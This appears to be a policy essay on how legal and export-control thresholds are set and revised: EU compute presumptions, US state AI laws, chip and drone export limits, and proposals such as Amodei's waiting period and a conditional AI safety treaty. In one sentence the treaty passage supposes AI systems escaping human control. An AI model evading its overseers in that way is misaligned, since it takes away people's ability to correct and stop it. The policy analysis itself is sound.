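This is probably the closest test so far of a conditional start against a fixed one for AI rules, and legislators chose the fixed one. It is limited evidence about capability thresholds, because the proposal already included two final dates and Parliament gave up only the chance of an early start. A condition without a final date would have been much riskier, since a committee could have delayed the law indefinitely. Still, legislators found it too uncertain to make the start depend on whether a standard had been published,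 which is much easier to check than whether a model has become dangerous.

### The presumption at $10^{25}$ operations

The EU AI Act has a technical trigger for general-purpose models. Article 51 classifies a model as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which evaluators are to assess with suitable tools and benchmarks. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The developer of a model classified this way has extra duties, including assessing and reducing the risks and reporting serious incidents.

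Capability is the legal test, but regulators can use compute as a proxy for it until there is an agreed benchmark. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will.

The provider can contest the presumption, but according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), it has to show from the model's capabilities that the model does not present a systemic risk. Suppose a company uses $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train a model, but the training goes badly and the model is weaker than older ones below the threshold. The company could submit benchmark scores as evidence. The Commission could reply that the company hadn't tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities. Since the burden of proof is on the company, the presumption would probably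 stand unless the scores were very low.

The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. It must consider the criteria in an annex, which include the model's size, its benchmark results and how many businesses use it. This matters most for distilled models, which learn by imitating larger ones. But the Commission has to notice such a model and justify classifying it, whereas the compute threshold applies without any decision.

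### Who can change the figure

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission can do this without new legislation by adopting a delegated act, a rule it writes under a power granted by Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. Either body can block the act within three months, or within six if either asks for an extension. Either can also revoke the power, which lasts for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless one of them objects.

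As of early September 2026, the Commission had not used this power to change the figure. Neither the Omnibus nor the Commission's proposal for it amended Article 51. Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold to $10^{26}$ and review it periodically, and notes that the Act contains no formula for adjusting it automatically.

Article 51 gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that might justify changing the threshold, but it isn't obvious whether the threshold should go up or down. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, while more efficient hardware may be a reason to raise it, because more developers can then pass it.

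How a threshold should change over time depends on its purpose. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes the aim as singling out the most advanced models, which at the time came from a handful of companies. For that purpose, the threshold should rise with the frontier. If the aim is to cover every model above a given level of danger, the threshold should stay where it is or fall as algorithms improve, since a model that could help cause a disaster in 2024 could still do so in 2026, even if its competitors are bigger. The Act supports both readings because it defines systemic risk by a model's effects but directs the Commission to follow the state of the art.

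### What a fixed figure does as training grows

If nobody changes the figure, it will cover more and more models. According to Ansari, the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months.

Suppose five models released this year took more than $10^{25}$ operations to train, and ten took more than a quarter of that. If every developer uses four times as much compute next year, ten of the new models will be above $10^{25}$. The table continues the pattern, assuming that the number of models above a given amount of compute doubles each time that amount is divided by four.

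| Year | New models above $10^{25}$ | Figure that would cover only the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 5 | $10^{25}$ |
| 1 | 10 | $4 \times 10^{25}$ |
| 2 | 20 | $1.6 \times 10^{26}$ |
| 3 | 40 | $6.4 \times 10^{26}$ |

In three years the law goes from covering five new models a year to 40, although no official has decided that 40 models need this kind of supervision. The real numbers will be different, because small developers may not expand as fast as large ones, but the number of covered models will still rise as long as training keeps growing.

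The Commission would have to quadruple the threshold every year to keep covering only the top five. Raising it once to $10^{26}$ would help for about 20 months, the time training compute takes to grow tenfold at this pace. If Parliament or the Council used the full six months to consider the change, frontier training compute would double before it took effect.

The threshold could also rise too quickly. If the Commission raised it every year on a fixed schedule and the growth of training runs then slowed, it would eventually exceed even the largest runs and cover no models. An automatic formula would have to be based on the actual size of training runs.

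### California and New York

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Ansari lists as revoked, required developers to report on models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. President Trump withdrew the order in January 2025, so the threshold lost its legal force through a change of government rather than a change in the technology.

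States have since passed their own laws. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, uses the same figure of $10^{26}$ operations to define a frontier model and counts the compute used for later fine-tuning. It also classes a frontier developer as "large" if the developer and its affiliates had more than 500 million dollars in revenue in the previous calendar year. All frontier developers have to report serious safety incidents, but only large ones have to publish a safety framework.

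New York changed the threshold in its RAISE Act before the law took effect. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than 100 million dollars on compute for frontier models. The version that takes effect in January 2027 instead uses California's test of 500 million dollars in revenue. The spending test would have covered a start-up that spends 200 million dollars on training and sells nothing, but under the revenue test it isn't a large developer, even if its model is as capable as any competitor's.

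Revenue is easy to verify from a company's accounts, and a revenue threshold spares small firms from heavy paperwork, but it takes effect late. A company whose revenue passes 500 million dollars in February 2027 becomes a large developer only in January 2028. At the pace of the example above, its training runs could have nearly quadrupled by then.

From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must assess each year whether the definitions of a frontier model and of the two kinds of developer still fit the technology, and recommend changes. Only the state legislature can change the figures, by passing a bill. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new law, but has no fixed date for doing so. A yearly review by a body that can also change the figure, subject to a veto, would suit a fast-moving threshold better than either arrangement.

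California's law also gives legal force to thresholds that companies set for themselves. A large developer must describe in its framework the capability thresholds it uses to identify catastrophic risks, and how it takes account of national and international standards. It must then follow the framework or face a penalty of up to one million dollars per violation. But it may rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company whose model was approaching one of its own thresholds could therefore raise the threshold, publish its reasons and probably stay within the law.

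## How export-control regimes set and revise technical limits

Governments set the technical limits used in export control, whereas an AI developer in California may rewrite its own thresholds. The limits on export-control lists, called control parameters, determine whether an item needs an export licence. Examples include operations per second for a computer, or range and payload for a missile. Officials have been revising the limits for computers for decades, so export control offers one of the longest records of attempts to keep a technical limit up to date as the technology changes quickly.

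Officials can still approve exports that require a licence. They may judge each application on its merits, or start from a "presumption of denial" and refuse unless the applicant has an unusually good case. The requirement may also apply only to some destinations. A government can therefore relax a control without changing the technical limit, by moving a country into a more trusted group or telling officials to review applications more generously.

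### A limit between two bounds

In 1995 the US Department of Commerce paid for a study of whether limits on computer exports still made sense. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) argued that the limits rested on three premises: some problems of great importance to national security need powerful computers, some countries of concern have the skills to work on those problems, and the computers have features that let governments control who gets them.

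The study turned these premises into two bounds. The lower bound, $B$, is the performance that a country of concern can get whatever other governments do, because its own engineers can build the machine or because too many dealers sell it for anyone to police them. The upper bound, $U$, is the performance that the feared use requires. If several uses are feared, $U$ belongs to the least demanding one that still lies above $B$. A limit $L$ is defensible only if

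$$B < L \le U$$

If the limit is below $B$, exporters lose sales but nobody is prevented from getting computers. Setting it above $U$ lets buyers get a machine capable of the use regulators fear without applying for a licence.

To estimate $B$, Goodman and colleagues considered a computer's size, how easily its owner could upgrade it, how many units its makers produced and how many channels they sold it through. They allowed up to two years for a new product to become uncontrollable. They measured performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and found one group of military research uses starting at about 7,000 MTOPS and a group of operational uses, such as battlefield surveillance, starting at about 10,000. The table compares these starting points with their forecast for the lower bound.

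| Date | Lower bound (MTOPS) | Limits that would control the research uses | Limits that would control the operational uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1995 | 4,000–5,000 | 5,000 to 7,000 | 5,000 to 10,000 |
| Late 1996 or 1997 | 7,500 | None | 7,500 to 10,000 |
| Before 2000 | Over 16,000 | None | None |

If the lower bound had grown at a constant percentage rate from 7,500 at the start of 1997 to 16,000 at the end of 1999, it would have passed 10,000 in about February 1998. After that, any limit high enough to enforce would have been too high to stop either group of uses. The government could still have set a limit of 20,000, but only to prevent some other use that needed at least that much, which it would have had to name.

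Goodman and colleagues suspected that most military uses were already possible on computers whose export governments could not control, or would be by the end of the decade. The follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, concluded that controls were still viable but "much weaker than in the past". Its researchers found it increasingly hard to name a use that was extremely important, likely to interest a country of concern and possible only on a computer whose export governments could control.

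The upper bound had weaker support than the lower bound. Goodman and colleagues admitted that hard data on how much computing each use required was inadequate and often didn't exist. They also relied on how much computing American programmes used, but a foreign weapons designer might have managed with less by accepting cruder results or waiting longer. Critics later faulted the study for lacking empirical evidence.

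Even with perfect estimates in mid-1995, a cautious government could have picked a limit near 5,000 MTOPS, while a government more worried about its computer industry could have picked 7,000. In 1998 GAO, the US Congress's audit office, said the study had found that control below 7,000 MTOPS was too expensive. That limit is well above the study's estimate for 1995 and close to its forecast for 1997. Using the forecast makes sense if the limit has to last two years, but it gives up some control at the start.

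### Computer limits from MTOPS to Adjusted Peak Performance

The US government raised its limits in 1996 and then kept raising them. The table shows the limits for "Tier 3", a group of countries that included China, Russia and India. For 1999 to 2002, the table gives the year the government announced each change.

| Year | Limit for Tier 3 countries |
|---|---|
| 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian buyers |
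| 1999 | 6,500 for military buyers, 12,300 for civilian buyers |
| 2001 | 85,000 for both |
| 2002 | 190,000 for both |
| 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops, a new unit |
| 2011 | 1.5 weighted teraflops |

Both bounds were failing at the time of the 1999 increase, according to a statement from that time that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls) has kept online. Computers that had counted as high-performance in 1995 were about to go on sale in the tens of thousands, and US companies expected to sell single chips above 2,000 MTOPS within months. Computers across the whole range of performance had military uses, and the national security agencies could find "no definitive line" between levels of computing power.

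If feared uses exist at every level, there is always one just above the lower bound $B$, so the upper bound $U$ is barely higher than $B$. The limit then has to rise with the market, and each increase leaves another set of feared uses uncontrolled. This is roughly what happened between 1996 and 2002, when the limit for civilian buyers became 27 times as high.

The National Defense Authorization Act for 1998 slowed revisions by requiring the president to send Congress a report justifying any new limit for Tier 3 countries, then wait 180 days before applying it. Congress later cut the wait to 60 days. The limit for civilian buyers rose by an average of about 73 per cent a year between 1996 and 2002. At that pace, a limit that was right on the day of the report would have been about 24 per cent too low after 180 days and about 9 per cent too low after 60.

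By 2006, MTOPS had become a poor measure of computer performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that MTOPS counted operations on short numbers, which ordinary chips had started to perform in bulk for video and sound, so it overstated their scientific ability by up to a factor of two. MTOPS also hardly distinguished a group of cheap processors from a vector supercomputer, which applies each instruction to a whole row of numbers at once and was much better at some military work.

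The replacement, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), counts only calculations on 64-bit numbers, the kind that scientific simulations need, and weights them by type of processor:

$$\text{APP} = 0.9 \times R_{\text{vector}} + 0.3 \times R_{\text{other}}$$

Here $R$ is the peak speed in trillions of operations a second, and the result is in weighted teraflops. Under a limit of 0.75, a vector machine with a peak of 1 trillion operations a second needs a licence because it scores 0.9, while an ordinary cluster with twice that peak scores 0.6 and doesn't need one. BIS called the weight of 0.3 a rough approximation of how the two kinds of machine compared over a range of real applications.

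Officials chose 0.75 because it fit between the two bounds. A lower limit would have been pointless because Chinese institutions already had clusters of ordinary processors on the list of the world's 500 fastest computers. The 0.75 limit still covered the specialised machines that the US Departments of Defense and Energy used for weapons research. Officials also considered which machines they could realistically control and whether the limit treated comparable products equally.

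The change took about two years. The departments did their assessment in 2004, the United States proposed the new limit to its partners in April 2005, the partners agreed in December, the president reported to Congress on 3 February 2006, and the rule took effect on 24 April. The 2011 increase was slower. Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers* reproduces a notice showing that the partners agreed to it in December 2009, but the president's report did not reach Congress until February 2011.

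Officials also lost track of some figures. One provision on licence reviews exempted computers of up to 500 MTOPS, a figure set when the main limit was 260. Officials raised the main limit several times but, by their own account, repeatedly overlooked the exemption. Another limit, for sales to countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism, was still 6 MTOPS in 2006, about the speed of a 1980s Intel 386 processor. BIS kept that limit and converted it to 0.00001 weighted teraflops.

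The 2006 rule also moved Bulgaria from Tier 3 to the most trusted group, although no Bulgarian computer had crossed a threshold. American officials trusted Bulgaria more because it had joined NATO and the main export-control regimes and had improved its own controls.

### Total Processing Performance and AI chips

APP is a poor measure of AI chips because AI models mostly use numbers of 16 bits or fewer, which APP ignores. In October 2022 BIS therefore adopted a different measure in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, which restricted exports of advanced chips to China. The measure is now called Total Processing Performance (TPP):

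$$\text{TPP} = \text{trillions of operations per second} \times \text{bits per operation}$$

A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. If a chip works at several precisions, the one with the highest product of operations per second and number of bits counts. A chip can typically do twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones, so multiplying by the number of bits gives the same product for both.

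| Chip | Operations per second at 16 bits | TPP | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 trillion | 4,992 | About 2,000 GB/s |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 trillion | 2,368 | 4,000 GB/s |
| Nvidia H200 | 989.5 trillion | 15,832 | 4,800 GB/s |
| AMD MI325X | 1,300 trillion | 20,800 | 6,000 GB/s |

The figures for the H200 and MI325X come from Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, a post by a company that installs data-centre hardware.

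The 2022 rule covered a chip if it reached 4,800 on this measure and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. The A100 met both conditions. Nvidia then made the A800 for China, with the same computing speed but a slower connection of 400 gigabytes a second, so the rule did not cover it. A developer could still train large models on it.

A year later BIS closed this gap with a second *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which dropped connection speed as a condition and required a licence for any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. The rule also covered chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres, was high enough. Without this provision, a manufacturer could have split one powerful chip into three small ones of 1,600 each and sold them together.

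Nvidia designed the H20 to fall below the new limits. The rule covered medium-density chips from a TPP of 2,400, and the H20 has 2,368. But its memory is fast, and a model writing text spends much of its time reading from memory. *The H20 Problem*, by the Institute for Progress, says the H20 is about 20 per cent faster at inference than the H100, a banned chip with nearly seven times its TPP. The think tank wanted BIS to block the H20 and write a limit that covers inference chips.

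In 2025 the US government changed its treatment of Nvidia's H20 chip twice, neither time because of a new measurement of the chip. In April it told Nvidia that it needed an export licence for the H20 after all, but did not publish a new limit. That summer it reversed itself and agreed to grant licences in return for 15 per cent of the revenue.

The H200 decision followed the same pattern on a larger scale. On 8 December 2025, according to JD Supra, President Trump announced that Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X could go to China in exchange for a 25 per cent fee. Five weeks later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The MI325X is within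 1 per cent of the TPP limit. The rule kept the licence requirement and changed only how officials review applications.

The president named the two chips first, and BIS then published limits just high enough to include them. When it announced the rule, BIS quoted the under secretary in charge as saying that "export controls should evolve with changes in technology". That explanation has some merit, since Nvidia had newer and faster chips by then.

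For a threshold clause, the conditions on these sales are more interesting than the figures. Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States. Before export, an independent American laboratory with no financial interest in the sale must confirm the chip's specifications on samples it selects. Outside verification is much easier for a chip than for an AI model because a chip's peak speed is a fixed physical property, and measuring it doesn't depend on how well the tester can elicit it.

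The two-bound test shows a deeper weakness in TPP as a limit. Training a large model takes a certain total amount of computing, which a developer can get from many slow chips or a few fast ones. Matching the raw speed of 1,000 H200s takes about 6,700 H20s. This costs more in electricity and networking, but it is possible, so the feared use doesn't require any minimum performance per chip. A limit on single chips can make AI development slower and more expensive, but it has no upper bound in Goodman and colleagues' sense.

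In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security added a limit on total computing power in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Chinese companies had been able to rent chips abroad that they couldn't import. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know their chips are going to a data centre that will provide companies based in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries with more than 12 million in aggregate total processing performance (TPP). The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that are linked and work as a unit.

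Dividing 12 million by 15,832 gives 757 H200s. If each performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, the rate assumed earlier for a training run, they would need a little over a year to reach $10^{25}$ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The limit allows ordinary business use and probably rules out a frontier training run at a single site. A developer might still rent just under the limit from several unconnected operators, though running one training job across them would be difficult.

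Chip sellers often don't know who a data centre's customers are, though its operator does. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that if the operator can't or won't provide enough information, the rule presumes that the seller knows it needs a licence. This puts the burden of proof on the party that wants the sale to go ahead.

As of early December 2026, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to about 45 countries, and to companies based in China wherever they operate. The November rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the list because buyers there might pass chips on, but it exempted American companies. Most applications to send chips to the United Arab Emirates get a presumption of approval. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence, unless they only run recommendation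 systems for shops or social media.

These controls may not survive a court challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that renting computing power fell outside its regulations, and had supported a bill to extend its authority. BIS's announcement attributes the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government.

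### A limit that moved with open models

The November rule also repealed an unusual control on exports of AI model weights, listed as 4E091. The Biden administration had issued it in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which would also have controlled chip exports. The control applied to models trained with at least $10^{26}$ operations, but it exempted models whose developers had published the weights and any closed model less powerful than the best open one.

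If the best open model had matched a closed model trained with $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations, any weaker closed model would have been free to export, even if it had taken more than $10^{26}$ operations to train. If somebody had then published a better open model, the effective limit would have risen again that day, without a review, a report to Congress or a vote among allies.

This in effect writes Goodman and colleagues' lower bound into the rule. A limit on closed models is pointless if a foreign buyer can download an equally good model, so the limit should never fall behind what is freely available. In the 1990s, computer exporters had to wait for officials to notice that the market had changed.

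The exemption had weaknesses too. Any company, including one in a country that the control was meant to restrain, could have loosened the control by publishing a strong model. A model can also be weaker overall than the best open one but better at designing weapons, so somebody would still have had to decide which comparison counted. The rule also set no upper bound. If open models had become good enough for the feared uses, the limit would have kept rising even though it no longer prevented any of them. That would have accurately reflected what export control could do, but the danger would have needed some other response.

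Nobody found out how the exemption would work in practice. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* notes that exporters did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May 2025, and days before that date the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster connects the decision to protests from industry and US allies over the rule's worldwide licensing system for chips. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists 4E091 among the parts that the government formally removed in November 2026. The control ended because of a change of government, not because an open model had made it obsolete.

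### Consensus and deadlock in the Wassenaar Arrangement

A country's export limit depends on other countries' limits to be effective. If one government controls a machine and another doesn't, buyers go to the second, and the effective limit rises to whatever that country sells. Western governments therefore coordinated their lists during the Cold War through a committee called CoCom, founded in 1949. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls—International Coordination*, they dissolved it in 1994 and, with dozens of other states, including Russia, set up the Wassenaar Arrangement, which is open to almost any country and publishes its control lists.

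Wassenaar's members decide by consensus, and each then puts the control list into its own law. A single state can therefore block a proposal, and an agreed change can take effect late in a country whose government is slow to adopt it, as the United States was with the computer limit agreed in 2009. ISO and IEC also use the term "consensus", but their committees can outvote a persistent objector.

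Members have often failed to agree since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, says that the arrangement has failed to adopt several major proposals in that time. Expelling Russia isn't realistic. According to an analysis reported in WorldECR (2024), a trade journal, Russia would not vote for its own removal and values its ability to veto proposals that could harm its interests.

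Like-minded states have instead adopted matching controls on their own. In September 2024 the United States added 18 entries to its control list and revised nine others, covering semiconductors, quantum computing and 3D printing. Covington's *US Implements Plurilateral Export Controls Framework and Additional Controls* (2024) describes how the rule encourages other countries to adopt equivalent controls. Exporters need a licence to send the items almost anywhere, but they can use an exception for countries that have done so. A government that adopts the limits therefore spares its companies the US licensing process.

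CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* counts eleven countries that had adopted or announced similar controls: nine in Europe, plus Japan and Australia. The exceptions cover 24 technologies, though not every country qualifies for all of them.

The shared limit for quantum computers shows that technical parameters can be precise even when there is political deadlock. It combines the number of qubits with the error rate of a basic two-qubit operation. A machine with 34 qubits needs a licence only if its error rate is 1 in 10,000 or less, while a machine with 2,000 qubits needs one whatever its error rate. Between those sizes, the error-rate threshold rises in steps, because a larger machine can be useful with less reliable qubits.

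The European Union followed in September 2025, expanding its own list to include quantum technology, chip-making equipment and advanced computing circuits that Russia had blocked from the Wassenaar list (WorldECR, *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements*, 2025). The European Parliament had two months to object.

SIPRI considers Wassenaar still useful because its members discussed many of these controls there before adopting them separately. Those discussions give states that want a control a common text, which they can now use despite a veto. But adopting controls separately works only for technologies that the participating countries dominate. If China or another outsider makes an equivalent product, eleven countries can't stop its spread, however carefully they define it.

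### Range, payload and drones in the missile regime

The Missile Technology Control Regime, a 1987 political agreement that now has 35 members, uses a simpler limit and has hardly changed it. Its strictest category, Category I, covers complete rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kilograms, roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, for at least 300 kilometres. Members apply a "strong presumption of denial" to exports of these systems but have more discretion over Category II items.

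The two figures belong together because a missile can fly further with a lighter load. An exporter can't escape Category I by advertising a short range with a heavy warhead. As a rough guide, ignoring air resistance, the range of a short-range rocket is proportional to

$$\left[\ln\left(\frac{s + p + f}{s + p}\right)\right]^2$$

where $s$ is the weight of the empty rocket, $p$ the payload and $f$ the fuel. Take a rocket that weighs 1,000 kilograms empty, holds 3,000 kilograms of fuel, and carries 700 kilograms over 280 kilometres. On paper it is 20 kilometres short of the limit. Reducing the payload to 500 kilograms increases its range by about 17 per cent, to 327 kilometres, so it belongs in Category I. The regime's guidelines tell members to take this trade-off into account, which makes the limit much harder to evade than the chip limit of 2022.

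The definition treats drones the same way as missiles. This hardly mattered in 1987, but large surveillance and attack drones such as the American Reaper later met both conditions. The limit was based on what a nuclear attack required, and these drones met it for other reasons. A drone that flies out, watches a road for a day and returns is a poor way to deliver a nuclear weapon. New Paradigms Forum's *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*, which makes the official case for relaxing the controls, calls the regime "gravely out of date" for many such aircraft.

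The regular remedy would have been to add a third quantity, such as speed. The United States proposed a change to the regime in March 2018, but the members did not adopt it. On 24 July 2020 the first Trump administration applied a similar rule on its own. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* reports that the government would treat a "carefully selected subset" of Category I drones with a maximum speed below 800 kilometres an hour as Category II. The rule covered the Reaper, the Predator and the larger Global Hawk.

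The policy covered only "carefully selected" drones, so a slow drone qualified only if the government also chose to include it. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* records that BIS put the policy into its regulations in January 2021 and that the Biden administration kept it.

In September 2025 the second Trump administration went further, deciding to review exports of advanced drones case by case, as it did exports of fighter aircraft. Reuters' *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (2025) reported that the change opened the way for the sale of more than 100 Reaper-type drones to Saudi Arabia, and would help the United Arab Emirates and countries in Eastern Europe that had struggled to buy them. The State Department promised in a factsheet, quoted in Arms Control Today's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to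 Fast Track Drone Sales*, that transfers would still not contribute to the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

The regime's text still has the same range and payload figures. Its members never agreed to exempt slow drones, and any other member can still reinterpret the limit for its own products. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* calls for more radical reform than the American changes, on the grounds that spreading US-made missiles and drones to friendly countries now helps security. Changing the range or payload limits could not settle that argument, because it is about who should have the weapons.

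### Which changes were technical and which were political

One way to tell a technical revision from a political one is to ask whether a different government, facing the same technology, would have made the same change. A different government would almost certainly have switched from MTOPS to APP. MTOPS could no longer be used to distinguish dangerous machines from ordinary ones, and 40 states, including Russia, agreed on its replacement. The increases in the computer limit between 1996 and 2002 were mostly technical too, since the Clinton and Bush administrations both made them as faster machines became common. The 2023 chip rule also followed from the technical discovery that a chip with a slower connection could still train large models.

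Politics explains most of the rest. The Reaper met the 300-kilometre range and 500-kilogram payload thresholds before 2020 and still met them in 2025, but the United States treated it three different ways. The United States set the technical limits for the H200 and MI325X chips after deciding to allow their sale. Russia's veto at Wassenaar concerned its relations with the other members. The alternative lists outside Wassenaar combined a political choice of partners with detailed limits worked out by engineers.

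Governments usually made the political changes without altering the original figure. They reinterpreted it, reviewed applications more generously or moved countries between groups. A threshold clause that protects only the figure would therefore not prevent most of these changes. To prevent them, the clause would also have to fix who falls under the rule, how officials apply it and who may interpret its terms.

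In nearly every case, officials also had to decide on each change after the technology had advanced. Only the exemption for models weaker than the best open model had a limit that would have adjusted automatically, and the government withdrew that exemption before it applied.

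## How automatic the change should be

A threshold clause can change the rules automatically, as the export exemption tied to the best open model would have done, or it can leave the change to officials. Its drafters therefore have to choose how much to leave undecided until the threshold is crossed.

Under an *automatic* clause, a finding that the threshold has been crossed changes the rules without a further decision. A *delegated* clause names a body that must then decide what changes, within set limits and preferably by a set date. Under a *discretionary* clause, the finding only starts a discussion, which may end without any change.

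The invented hacking clause is automatic because the standard becomes compulsory 90 days after the Institute's finding. A delegated version could give the Institute 60 days to choose which developers must comply and when, with a delay of at most a year. In a discretionary version, the Institute would send its result to parliament, which could hold hearings, pass a law or do nothing. Somebody has to make the finding in all three versions, and an automatic clause removes only the decision that would otherwise follow it.

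### Amodei's proposed law

Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) combines an automatic rule with a delegated one. He had argued in the first essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), that developers should slow down enough for work on the risks to keep up. In the sequel, he gives "an early outline" of a US law with five principles. Three would always apply to frontier companies, which would have to assess risks before training a model or using it internally, submit to outside tests, and accept embedded evaluators. The other two depend on how capable a model is.

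Dario Amodei's plan would give a qualified agency the power to block models. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile column that summarizes the plan in detail, the agency would set capability thresholds and the safety and security requirements that go with them. The agency would then block the training or deployment of any model that passed a threshold without meeting the requirements, even if the model posed no imminent danger. Amodei names CAISSI, the AI safety body at NIST, as a suitable agency. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he proposes no values for the thresholds.

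Suppose the agency ruled that any model able to complete the 32-step attack on the simulated corporate network must have weights that a skilled criminal group couldn't steal. A developer whose model reached that level would have to stop and improve its security unless it already met the requirement. This is a delegated clause, because the law would fix the kind of consequence and leave the values and requirements to the agency.

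The other principle is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days after a developer trains a significantly more capable model. During that time, the developer could not use the model to improve future frontier models, with narrow exceptions for safety work. This is nearly automatic, since it would apply to each such model without a new decision, but the agency could make the wait much longer at its discretion. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version and may extend it.

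During the wait, researchers can still use the older model. If the next model would take $W$ days of work with the older model's help, the new model makes the work go $s$ times as fast, and the wait is $w$ days, the next model takes

$$T = w + \frac{W - w}{s}$$

days, provided that the wait ends before the work does. The table uses $W = 180$.

| How much faster the new model makes the work | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
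|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 90 days | 97 days | 120 days | 135 days |
| 10 times | 18 days | 31 days | 72 days | 99 days |
| 100 times | 2 days | 16 days | 61 days | 91 days |

A 90-day wait makes the next model take one and a half times as long if AI doubles the speed of research, and over five times as long if AI makes research ten times as fast. The wait therefore has little effect when AI is an assistant, but a large one when AI builds its successor almost alone. Amodei compares the wait to the control rods that keep a nuclear reactor from running away.

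The wait slows progress less after several generations, because the older model that researchers may keep using is by then fast too. If that model could develop its successor in 50 days, the successor would exist before a 60-day wait ended. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (Common Dreams, 2026) quotes a related criticism from Andrew Yoon of the AI safety non-profit CivAI, who says nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. The figures in the table support him. With a tenfold speed-up and a 90-day wait, the next model still arrives in 99 days instead of 180.

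Even the automatic part needs someone to judge which models are "significantly more capable" and which research counts as safety work. Under Anthropic's 14-day rule, as Tech Trenches complains, the company itself decides what is safety work and what is capabilities work. A legal waiting period would need an official definition of safety work, and developers would have a strong incentive to describe their work as safety research.

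### Proposals between states

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would be close to an automatic rule for governments. Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, proposed it in TIME in November 2024 in *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem*. The signatories, including at least the United States and China, would agree to halt potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control. Governments would agree on this consequence now and leave AI safety institutes in several countries to decide how close is too close. However, an institute that answers to a government may find it hard to announce a result that stops its own country's industry.

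*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), by Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Barten, proposes a more detailed version that uses a compute threshold to decide which models need strict oversight. A network of safety institutes would oversee audits of those models and of their developers' security and management, and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Oversight would therefore begin automatically when a model reaches the threshold, while the decision to pause would be delegated to the network.

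OpenAI's call in September 2026 leaves more to later decisions. The company asked for mandatory national safety rules and for international standards under American leadership, without a licensing system. With no licence to revoke, a finding that a model had crossed the threshold would stop it only if the standards required the developer to stop, and governments would have to negotiate that requirement.

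The Paris call is even looser. President Emmanuel Macron announced it on 9 November 2026 after an online meeting of about 50 political leaders, company executives and researchers. Arab48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) lists its main commitments: independent evaluations of advanced models, shared technical criteria for comparing their safety, common rules for reporting serious incidents, and mechanisms to shut a model down when necessary. Six states signed it (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain), along with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Britain, Japan and the United States, which sent its treasury secretary, took part in the meeting but did not sign.

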